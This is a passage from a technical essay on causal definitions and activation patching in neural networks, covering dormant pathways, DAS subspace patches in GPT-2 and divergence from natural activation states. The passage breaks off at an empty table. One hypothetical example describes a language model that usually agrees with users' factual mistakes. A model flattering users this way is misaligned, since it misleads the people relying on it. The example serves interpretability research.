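The ordering also allows some causes to be better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock call the world that results from a successful test a witness, and they grade each cause by its most normal witness. One example comes from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Only assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors often take them too. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. The professor and the assistant have the same role in the equation, but a world in which the professor follows the rule and takes no pen is more normal than one in which the assistant takes no pen.

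The same idea explains why people say a match caused a fire without mentioning the oxygen. The fire needed both, but a world without oxygen is much less normal than the actual one. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the presence of oxygen may count as a cause.

The dormant unit h₂ is much like the oxygen. On the input 1, the network outputs 1, and setting h₂ to 1 would change the output to 3. So h₂ = 0 passes the but-for test and, if we ignore normality, is a cause of the output under all three of Halpern's definitions. But h₂ is 0 on every input, which makes it a background condition, and an ordering that treats 0 as its only typical value removes it from the list of causes. Someone who plans to edit the network's activations might choose a different ordering, as someone working with the laboratory chamber would.

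In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the equations determine what happens after an intervention, and the normality ordering determines only which results can support a claim about actual causation. A patch that sets h₂ to 1 still gives an output of 3, whatever the modeler considers normal.

### Holding other variables at their actual values

In 2015, Halpern changed the definition itself. A contingency may no longer give a variable a new value. The tester picks a set W of variables, holds them at the values w that they actually have, and changes the candidate cause:

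(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w]¬φ.

This condition replaces all of AC2, because AC2(b) follows automatically. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the new definition is a cause under both older definitions.

In an example from Brad Weslake, a lamp comes on if at least two of three switches are in the same position, and each switch can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on. A's position seems irrelevant, but the 2005 definition allows the tester to move B to 1. The lamp then depends on A, which makes A's position a cause. The 2015 definition does not allow the tester to move B, so A's position is not a cause.

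The definition handles the case of the two arsonists differently. Neither match alone is a cause of the fire, because the other match stays lit. The two matches together are a cause, and each is part of it. Similarly, the antidote alone does not cause the victim's survival, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together do. Halpern thinks this result is not so unreasonable, but also suggests using the normality ordering to exclude it.

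Combining the 2015 definition with the ordering finally stops doctor 2's omission from counting as a cause. The tester can't transfer responsibility from doctor 1, so any test of doctor 2's omission leads to a world of rank 3. The drawback is that if doctor 1 does treat Billy, the treatment by itself is no longer a cause of his recovery, because a world in which the responsible doctor fails to treat him has rank 2 and the actual world has rank 1.

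Under the 2015 definition, a researcher running a patching experiment can't use knockouts as background conditions, for example by replacing the activations of some attention heads with averages before testing another head. If two neurons each suffice for a behaviour, the researcher has to patch both and treat them as a joint cause.

The definition still lets the tester give the candidate cause any value in its range, which is enough to produce mixed states. With a base input of 1, the tester can set h₃ to 3, its value in the source run, and hold h₁ at 1, its value in the base run. No input produces both values. Holding variables at their actual values makes such mixtures more likely, because it stops the rest of the network from adjusting to the patch.

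*Causality Without Causal Models* defends the practice with an example about loans. An applicant's gender may affect a lender's decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. To study only the effect through salary, we can change the gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. This combination might never occur, but it isolates one route, as path patching does.

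The paper also considers backtracking, in which a change to one variable can imply changes to the variables that normally determine it. In a network, we could interpret "if h₃ had been 3" as "if the input had been one that makes h₃ equal to 3". The state would then be (3, 0, 3), and no dormant pathway could become active. But "if h₁ had been 3" leads to the same input and output. Backtracking would therefore make h₁ a cause of an output it does not affect.

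### Constraints on combinations of values

Beckers and colleagues instead build the forbidden combinations into the causal model as constraints. In their models, [Y←y]φ is true if φ holds in every state that satisfies both the equations and the constraints after the intervention. If no state satisfies both, [Y←y]φ is true for any φ.

The original AC2(a) can hold vacuously in such a model when an intervention has no solution. Suppose we add a variable V to the three-unit network, with the constraint V = (h₁ + h₂)/√2. On the input 1, the equations give h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so V is 1/√2. If we set V to 3/√2 and change nothing else, the model has no solution. Any claim about the output is then vacuously true, including that it would be 3 and that it would be 100. AC2(a) would hold for any φ, and V would count as a cause even of h₃ = 1. The tester therefore has to require that the intervention has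 at least one solution, which the notation of Beckers and colleagues can express.

To get a solution, the experimenter has to disconnect some neurons from their equations so that the constraint can determine their values. Since V alone does not fix both h₁ and h₂, the model also needs the perpendicular coordinate, U = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, with its own equation, U = x/√2. On the input 1, U stays at 1/√2 while the patch sets V to 3/√2, and the two constraints have a single solution:

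h₁ = (V + U)/√2 = 2,  h₂ = (V − U)/√2 = 1.

This is the state (2, 1, 1), with an output of 3. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar choice for a point in a plane. To change its horizontal coordinate, one can slide it sideways, move it along the line through the origin or rotate it about the origin, and each option disconnects different variables. Constraints therefore make a subspace patch precise without excluding it, because (2, 1, 1) satisfies both definitions.

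A modeler could also add a constraint that every state must be reachable. Setting h₃ to 3 on the input 1 would then have no solution until the modeler disconnected h₁, and the constraint would change h₁ to 3 as well. But setting h₁ to 3 and disconnecting h₃ would also give (3, 0, 3), so h₁ would again seem to control the output. Beckers and colleagues intend their constraints for non-causal relations, such as the one between V and the neurons. The equality of h₁ and h₃ is not such a relation, because it holds by virtue of the input that determines both and not by definition.

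They also suggest a looser version that accepts any state within some distance α of one that satisfies the constraints. This would avoid excluding a state because of tiny numerical noise, but the result can depend on which variables the distance includes. If it includes only the three hidden units, the patch through the dormant unit, (2, 1, 1), is about 1.22 from the nearest reachable state, and the patch of h₃, (1, 0, 3), is about 1.41 away. A limit of 1.3 would allow the first and exclude the second. If the distance also includes the output, the values become 1.73 and 1.63, and a limit of 1.7 would exclude the first and allow the second.

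Spencer Peters and Halpern have developed a more general model, the generalized structural equations model, which Beckers and colleagues compare with their own. It replaces the equations with a function that takes a context and an intervention and returns the set of states that could result. The modeler can limit the interventions to a permitted list. A forbidden patch then has no result, which avoids the vacuous truths. For a neural network, the experimenter can find each result by running the patched network. But the framework does not determine which patches belong on the list, so the modeler would have to defend the list just as they would have to defend E.

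### Objections to normality

Some philosophers think normality has no place in a theory of causation. Halpern and Hitchcock quote David Lewis, who called it "invidious discrimination" to pick out some causes and demote others to mere conditions. On this view, the oxygen caused the fire just as much as the match did, and people leave it out only because it is not worth mentioning. Norms also vary between people and societies, so a definition that includes them seems to make causation subjective.

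Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part of causation lies in the equations. They see nothing wrong with letting norms affect claims about actual causation, which serve other purposes, such as assigning responsibility or finding something to correct. This answer is reasonable for lawyers but helps less in interpretability. A researcher who wants to know how a network computes its outputs may be asking about the equations, which include the network's response to states that no input produces. Normality becomes relevant when the researcher wants to explain why the network gave a particular answer.

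Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that better causal models can handle the troublesome examples without any appeal to normality. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves describe such a model for the bodyguard and call it arguably preferable. It adds a variable PN, which is 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison:

PN = B ∧ ¬A,  VS = A ∨ PN.

In the actual situation there is no poison to neutralize, so PN = 0. The antidote now fails AC2(b), because the victim dies if the assassin poisons the coffee, the bodyguard adds the antidote, and PN stays at 0. The original definition dealt with Billy's throw in the same way.

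Extra variables are easy to add to a model of a network because an experimenter can record every intermediate activation. But adding them doesn't exclude a plain patch through a dormant pathway, which passes AC2(b) however many variables the model contains because, unlike the antidote, it needs no contingency.

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, accept that normality affects causal judgments but object to putting what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single ordering. In their version of the pen example, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8. The probability that both take one is 0.56, and the probability that only the assistant does is 0.24. By frequency alone, the actual situation, in which both take a pen, is more normal than the one in which the professor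 obeys the rule, so the professor would not be a cause. The intended verdict that the professor is a cause depends entirely on the rule. They therefore use probabilities for what usually happens and represent norms separately.

The same conflict can arise in a language model. Suppose a model usually agrees with users' factual mistakes, although its developers trained it to correct them. To find out which component is responsible, a researcher copies activations from one of the rare runs in which the model corrected the user. If normality means frequency, this source run is less normal than the base run, and the ordering may exclude the patch. If normality means proper functioning, the source run is more normal, and the ordering supports the patch. The researcher has to decide which kind of normality is relevant before applying the ordering.

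## Experiments on patched subspaces in trained language models

Makelov and colleagues built the dormant unit into their three-unit network by hand. In 2023 they found a direction in GPT-2 small, a trained model, that seems to behave the same way. That result began a dispute about what a successful subspace patch shows, and experiments on larger models have since added considerable evidence.

### The name task in GPT-2 small

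In the name task, the model must produce whichever of two names is not repeated. Wang and colleagues had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, whose signal at the last position of the prompt indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. The name mover heads in later layers read this signal and attend to the other name.

Since the signal has two main values, a single direction could carry it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such a direction at the last position, in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. But Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP layer, so one would expect DAS to succeed in the residual stream and fail in the MLP.

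Each test used two prompts that differ only in the order of the names in the first sentence ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). John is the repeated name in both prompts, so the right answer is "Mary". If a patch changes only the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John". Makelov and colleagues measured the model's preference for "Mary" as the difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities), and calculated the percentage by which each patch reduced it. A reduction of more than 100% means the model tends to prefer "John". They also recorded interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model answers "John". The names, objects, places and sentence template in the test prompts did not appear in DAS's training data.

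| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part (can affect the layer's output) | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part (disconnected) | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
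| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction looks like a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Its two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the strongest effect. Patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident of the right answer, and patching the row-space part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the mixture. By the first-order formula for a patch, about 39 of the 46.7 percentage points come from the difference between the prompts along the disconnected part. The layer's contribution to the name movers' attention normally depends only weakly on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends strongly on that order, and in the opposite direction.

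The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Every direction there is connected to some later component, so Makelov and colleagues kept only the part within the 192 dimensions that the three main name movers use to compute where to attend. This hardly weakened the patch. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. The S-inhibition heads were the only components whose output along the learned direction depended on the order of the names.

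So there is good evidence that this patch uses the model's normal pathway. But the model answers "John" only because the last position holds the signal from one prompt while the earlier positions hold the names in the other prompt's order. Almost certainly no prompt produces this combination, so a set E of reachable states would exclude the best-supported patch in the paper along with the suspect one.

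Two further experiments suggest that the MLP result did not depend on one particular direction or one layer's weights. In the first, DAS found a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP with a reduction of 62%, but the reduction fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues separated the disconnected parts of the subspace's directions from the rest. In the second, they trained DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output, which worked even better than the original direction. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the success of such a patch depends more on where the layer is than on what it computes.

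### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues give an argument for expecting such a direction in any MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature. If the feature has two values and lies along a direction u in the residual stream, a suspect patch needs two ingredients:

- **A direction that can change the feature.** The output matrix W_out has full rank and more inputs than outputs, so some change in the hidden activations will move the layer's output along u.
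- **A disconnected direction that varies with the feature.** The layer reads the residual stream, so its hidden activations also differ between the two values of the feature. Some of this difference should lie in the large disconnected subspace.

The second step is less certain, because the layer's non-linear function could scramble the difference. Makelov and colleagues tested this on ordinary text in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they compared the geometry of 250,000 sets of four activations before the non-linear function with their geometry in the disconnected subspace afterwards. One predicted the other well (r² of about 0.8 or more) in every layer except the first. They also proved that if the geometry is preserved exactly, the separation between the two values of the feature is preserved too.

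The argument makes it likely that a suitable direction exists in most such layers, but it gives little indication of how strong the patch will be or whether a particular training method will find that direction rather than another.

### Factual recall and model editing

The second set of experiments used GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, such as where a landmark is. For each pair and each MLP layer, DAS searched for a direction that, when patched, would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt, for example "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. DAS often found one. Neither patching only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output nor patching the whole layer changed the answer in this way.

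These patches are closely related to a way of editing facts in a model. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, changes an MLP layer's output matrix to

W′ = W_out + abᵀ,

where a and b are vectors. This is a rank-one edit. For a hidden activation x, it adds (b·x)a to the layer's output, so the addition always lies along a. A patch along v from a source activation x_s into a base activation x_b adds

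((x_s − x_b)·v) W_out v.

If a equals this vector and b·x_b = 1, the edit and the patch have the same effect on the base prompt at the patched position, so every such patch has a matching edit. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and applies at every position, but the model's answers hardly differed when Makelov and colleagues compared the two.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits with interventions on a single direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the interventions closed less than a thousandth of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1.

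This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can successfully edit a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. The edit can create its own route through the layer. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the edit, since edits are meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

### Objections to the evidence

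Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, replied in January 2024. Besides presenting their calculation for the three-unit network, they argued that the evidence from language models was weak.

They first object to the measure, arguing that the logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer stays the same. GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the name prompts right, so they regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. In earlier work on a larger model, Alpaca, they had seen interchange accuracies of around 85%.

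That example is not much like the actual case. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% would still leave the right name between 6 and 7 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that several heads carry the position signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer on its own. The effect is large for one direction in one layer, but a researcher who looked only at interchange accuracy would not have mistaken this direction for the position signal.

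Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves and got nearly the same results. Interchange accuracy was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of the layer's attention heads, 4% in the MLP activations, and 0% in the MLP's input and output. So the two groups agree that the MLP does not carry the position signal, but disagree about whether the 46.7% result was misleading or just weak.

The objection to the factual-recall experiments is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, DAS then only has to learn to return the other prompt's answer, and the direction probably would not work for any other fact. Training on one pair cannot separate a landmark's location from everything else that differs between the two prompts. These experiments show that suspect directions exist in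 many layers of GPT-2 XL, but not that DAS would find them if each direction had to work for many facts at once.

This objection applies less to the name task because the test prompts were new. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues keep the figures for GPT-2 small. They also say that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset, which partly agrees with the critics' position.

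In their reply, Wu and colleagues use the term "data-induced submanifold" for the activations that some input can produce. They argue that researchers should care about variation within this set, and add that interchange interventions stay within it by construction. In the three-unit network, however, even patching h₃ produces activations outside this set.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, but patching the whole residual stream, which includes that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz published an explanation of this difference in November 2026, with computer-checked proofs.

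Their approximate formula for the effect of patching along a direction d was (d·Δ)(w·d), where Δ is the source state minus the base state and w is the gradient of the output. Now take a complete set of directions d₁, …, dₙ at right angles to one another. Their effects add up to

(d₁·Δ)(w·d₁) + … + (dₙ·Δ)(w·dₙ) = w·Δ,

which is the effect of patching the whole state. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts, taken together, move the output back. In the three-unit network, patching from 3 into 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃ has effects of 2, −2 and 2, and the whole state has an effect of 2.

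A negative effect from patching part of a state can come entirely from how the experimenter divided the state, even if the network has no mechanism that opposes the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two units, where Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207. The second unit has the same value on both inputs, but patching along the halfway direction raises it by 0.354, and patching at right angles lowers it by the same amount.

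How far a single direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the change in the state and the direction that the output reads. If all the input pairs share one such direction, the largest possible effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 0° a part can't exceed the whole. The median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers, was 79.7°, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large.

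### What happens when the training objective changes

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 90 tasks in fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters to find out how much of this range it uses. They began with the readout, the final state from which the model computes its next token. Copying the whole readout from the source run reproduces that run's output exactly, so it has the same effect, T, as replacing the entire input.

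With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, DAS had an effect above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the source run's answer, so training continues to favour a larger effect after the patch has matched the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same initial directions with a squared error, which penalises effects that are too large as well as those that are too small. The typical result was within 3% of T. Only the objective had changed, so it must be responsible for most of the excess.

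In the name task with two names, DAS still exceeded T in all 13 cases where it was tested on new sentence templates. In other tasks, the excess often disappeared when the test pairs were built differently from the training pairs. Interchange accuracy, the measure that Wu and colleagues prefer, does not avoid the problem either. In about half of the cases where DAS exceeded T, it also had significantly higher accuracy than copying the whole state.

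Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the six smallest models at one layer and one part of the sentence at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the input change could reach. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, they changed a movie review from positive to negative. Copying the whole state at the review's verb in layer 10 had an effect of about 0.1 T, but patching the DAS direction there had an effect of 0.86 T.

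A squared error that targeted T did not solve the problem at these locations, because most of them produce only a small part of T. DAS came close to the effect of whole-state patching only when the squared error targeted that effect instead. An excess can occur even without training. Tanyel and Ayvaz computed two directions without training, the average change in the state and the average gradient, which had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of whole-state patching. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect.

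Changing the objective corrects the size of the effect but does not guarantee the right direction. In the three-unit network, a squared error whose target is the effect of patching the whole state would be equally low for h₃ and (1, 1, 0)/√2.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces whose values are as independent of each other as possible. It patches them only afterward, so the search for subspaces does not reward the effect of a patch. If two subspaces are nearly independent, their values can occur in almost any combination, so a patch is less likely to create an unnatural one. In the three-unit network, h₂ is constant and therefore independent of the other two units, so this method would separate h₂ from the pair h₁ and h₃. Patching the pair gives (3, 0, 3), which is reachable. But the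 method cannot separate h₁, which does nothing, from h₃, which carries the input.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it doesn't require choosing a direction or training anything. It gives the patched site a state that the source input produced. If all later computation depends on the input only through that site, as with the readout or all positions of a layer, the rest of the network repeats the source run.

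Most experiments patch a smaller site, where the network combines the source state with states from the base run. In the name task, copying the residual stream at every position would produce the source run's answer, "Mary", but copying only the last position produced "John" more than half the time. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar case in Pythia-410m. Copying the whole states of the words that express a review's sentiment had an effect of about 120% of T in two layers, so the mixture moved the output further than the source input did.

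How much such mixtures distort a result depends on whether a component's effect changes when other components change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for a name mover in GPT-2 small. They measured the effect of replacing the name mover's output before and after changing an S-inhibition head that feeds it. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, and a repetition with 24 new prompts gave similarly small changes. This suggests that mixtures cause little distortion for that connection, although they describe the result as exploratory.

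Kadu and colleagues also show that patching one site at a time is a poor way to discover such dependence. In 171 of 185 runs with pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. In general, no input produces these joint states. A modeler who disallowed them would therefore lose some of the best tests of whether the surroundings matter.

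In GPT-2 small, comparison with whole-state patching raises doubts about both learned directions. Patching the MLP direction has an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole layer has an effect of −8%. The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than its whole state, by 17 percentage points. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not conclude that the residual-stream direction is wrong. Their comparison measures the size of an effect, whereas the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe depends on how the effect arises. The evidence for the residual-stream direction comes from the heads that write to it and read from it, and its larger effect does not cancel that evidence.

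An excess also does not show that a patched state is unreachable. Suppose a network copies its two inputs into h₁ and h₂ and outputs h₁ − h₂. Let the base input be (1, 1) and the source input (3, 2). Patching the whole state raises the output from 0 to 1, but patching only h₁ gives the state (3, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 2. This is an excess, but the input (3, 1) produces the same state. Conversely, the state (2, 1, 1) in the three-unit network is unreachable and has no excess. An excess shows only that the patch had an effect that patching in the whole source state does not have at this site.

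The most suspicious cases are those where DAS changes the output in the intended direction but whole-state patching has no significant effect of that kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 locations where this was true even when the whole-state patch also included one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T. Much of the effect came through attention, since 75% of the total DAS effect at these locations disappeared when they held all later attention patterns at their base-run values. A learned direction can make the last position attend to a word that it would otherwise largely ignore, even if copying the word's whole state would not.

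These locations look much like dormant pathways, though nobody designed the models to contain them. But the experiments covered only the inputs of each task, and Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether some other input could activate the same pathways without a patch.

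## Measuring and reducing the distance from natural states

Requiring patched states to be exactly reachable would rule out even those with a trace of noise. Researchers instead measure how far patched states are from natural states and try to keep that distance small. Natural states are those they observe when the model runs unpatched.

### When a patch cannot leave the natural states

Suppose a component has two neurons and its natural states fill a disc of radius r around zero. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. No patch between natural states can land further from the centre, because the squared length of the patched state is the sum of one squared value from the source state and one from the base state, and neither is more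 than r².

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant, Simon Jerome Han and colleagues prove exactly when this problem cannot arise. Let M be the set of natural states of a component with d neurons, and let Iᵢ be the set of values that neuron i takes in M. Patching any group of neurons from any state in M into any other always gives a state in M if and only if

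M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d.

Patches never leave M exactly when M contains every combination of the neurons' individual values. If M contains every combination, a patch stays in M because it only produces another combination. Conversely, suppose patches never leave M, and choose any combination (t₁, …, t_d) of individual values. For each neuron i, some state in M has the value tᵢ there. Start with a state that has t₁, patch in t₂ from a state that has it, then t₃, and so on. Each patch stays in M, so the chosen combination is in M too.

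If M is also convex, so that it contains the line segment between any two of its states, each Iᵢ is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Without convexity, M could be another set, for example just the four corners of such a box.

This condition has a direct counterpart in causal models. An ordinary causal model gives each variable a range and lets a tester combine the values freely, so its possible settings form a box. If the natural states also form a box, E only needs to limit each variable's range. If they form any other convex shape, the modeler must either disallow some patches between natural states or allow some states that are not natural.

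In the three-unit network, for example, the natural states (x, 0, x) form a diagonal line, and the smallest box containing that line is the set of all states (a, 0, b). If this box is the set of allowable settings for the hidden units, the patch of h₃, which gives (1, 0, 3), is allowed, and the patch through the dormant unit, which gives (2, 1, 1), is not. Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering by typical values gave the same results, and both methods give the opposite results in the rotated description of the network.

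The theorem also does not establish how often patches leave M or how far they go. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, the worst case is still r√2, but it is very rare. If we pick two states at random on the surface and copy half the coordinates from one to the other, each half contributes about r²/2 to the squared length, so the patched state stays close to the surface. We therefore have to measure how far real interventions move a state.

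### Measured distances

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention in language models:

- **Mean-difference patching**, which adds the difference between two average states. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged the results over all layers.
- **Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions.** An SAE is a network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They replaced 2,000 activations in layer 25 of the same model with their reconstructions.
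- **DAS**, for which they used 1,000 patched states from an earlier experiment on a Llama-based model.

The experiments compared the changed states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so a baseline distance between natural samples was subtracted. All three methods moved states away from the natural distribution, even where the model's behaviour changed almost exactly as intended.

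These distances do not rank the methods, because the experiments used different layers and models, and activation sizes vary between them. The researchers chose layer 10 to illustrate mean-difference patching because it had the smallest distance, but noted that a smaller distance did not necessarily look like less divergence when they plotted the states.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the Fréchet distance between SAE reconstructions and natural states. This measure compares the averages and covariances of two sets of states. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the distance was 1.99 between reconstructed and natural states and 0.22 between two natural samples. In a model with eight billion parameters, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60.

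All these measures treat every direction in the state alike, so a change along a disconnected direction increases the distance as much as an equally large change that reverses the model's answer. A researcher therefore also needs to know which departures from the natural states matter.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a patched state divergent if it lies outside the natural states of the class it is supposed to imitate, and they distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Movement along a disconnected direction is usually harmless because it does not affect later layers. Their other harmless case involves values that normally vary together. Suppose two values in a state are (1, 1) on some inputs and (5, 5) on others, and the next layer uses only the sign of the second value. Patching the second value from a (1, 1) state into a (5, 5) state gives (5,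 1), which never occurs naturally. The second value is still positive, so the output is the same as for (5, 5), and the patch does not undermine the claim that the researcher has found a direction the network uses.

Pernicious divergence activates a dormant pathway, like the unit g₃ that is silent on every natural example, or causes a dormant behavioural change.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher claims. The slides for a talk on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguish claiming to have found *a* pathway that does something from claiming to have found *the* pathway. In the three-unit network, the patch that gives (2, 1, 1) is good evidence that changing h₂ can produce the output 3, but no evidence that the network normally produces its output that way.

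Even a change that has no effect on a layer's output can matter for some claims. For example, take a layer with the weights

W = [1, −1; 2, −2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Adding (1, 1) to the input changes the layer's outputs by 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. This is harmless if the claim is about the outputs, but it changes all four products that make up the sums, so it matters if the claim is about what each weight contributes. A researcher may also move a state along a disconnected direction deliberately, to check that it really is disconnected.

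Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all harmless divergences without favouring some scientific claims over others. For any such list, one can change the claim so that a divergence not on the list becomes harmless. The same argument applies to allowable settings, because a set E that suits a claim about a layer's output will be too permissive for a claim about its weights.

They also acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying harmful divergence. The available remedies mostly try to reduce divergence of every kind.

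### Training the patch to stay close

The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work, changes how DAS looks for a subspace. Ordinary DAS rewards only the right output after a patch. The new loss also compares the patched state ĥ with a target, h_CL, which is the average of natural states from inputs where the relevant variables have the values that the patch is supposed to produce:

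L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. The total loss is the usual DAS loss plus L_CL multiplied by a weight ε. In an experiment on the Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing interchange accuracy.

In the three-unit network, a patch from the input 3 into the input 1 has the target (3, 0, 3). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 3), which is 2 away from the target, and patching through the dormant unit gives (2, 1, 1), which is about 2.45 away. The loss is therefore lower for the patch of h₃, although (2, 1, 1) is closer to its nearest natural state than (1, 0, 3) is. The loss is lowest for the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which takes the state to (3, 0, 3) and so leaves h₂ at 0.

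But the preference for h₃ depends on the scale of h₁, which is arbitrary because h₁ has no effect on the output. If h₁'s values were twice as large, some patch through h₂ could give the output 3 and lie closer to the target than the patch of h₃.

Grant and colleagues also tested a modified loss that compares the states only within the subspaces assigned to causal variables. They constructed states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes. The covariance matrix they give for the two features is mathematically impossible, so at least one entry must be an error. On held-out classes, DAS with its usual loss had an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two features and an interchange accuracy of 0.997. With the modified loss alone, the distance fell to 0.007 and the accuracy was 0.9988.

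Accuracy was already almost perfect, so they used a harder test to see whether the smaller distance helped. They trained DAS on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. The modified loss gave higher accuracy than the usual one. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training correlated with lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73).

The size of that relationship is modest. The regression slope was −0.34, so a reduction of 0.025, as in the first experiment, would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also included three combinations of losses, so some other effect of the choice of loss could explain part of the relationship.

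The modified loss also provides little protection against the dormant unit in the three-unit network. A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the state the source value in that direction, 3/√2, which is also the target's value. If the network has only one causal variable, the loss depends only on the state's value in the patched direction, so it is as low for this direction as for h₃. With several variables, the loss is more useful because it also depends on whether the unpatched variables have values that normally accompany the patched one.

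Neither version guarantees that a patch avoids dormant pathways. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance only lowers the risk. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, object that the loss reduces divergence in general without targeting pernicious divergence.

The original loss corresponds to a set of allowable settings, E, made up of a region around each target, although the loss only discourages states outside the region. The region depends on the values that the base input gives the unpatched variables, so E varies with the context, as it did in Halpern's 2008 definition. If no input combines the intended values, there is no target and the method cannot assess the patch. The modified loss corresponds to a region that restricts only the causal subspaces.

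### Moving a patched state back

A researcher can also make an ordinary patch and then replace the result with the nearest acceptable state. One option is to project it onto the convex hull of the natural states, and another is to use a local approximation. For the local version, the researcher finds the natural states closest to the patched state x, computes their average μ, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which they vary most. If the columns of Q are those directions, the projected state is

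Π(x) = μ + QQᵀ(x − μ).

In the three-unit network, both methods move a patched state to the nearest point on the line of states (x, 0, x). For patches from the input 3 into the input 1, this has the following results:

| Patched part | Patched state | Output | Projected state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
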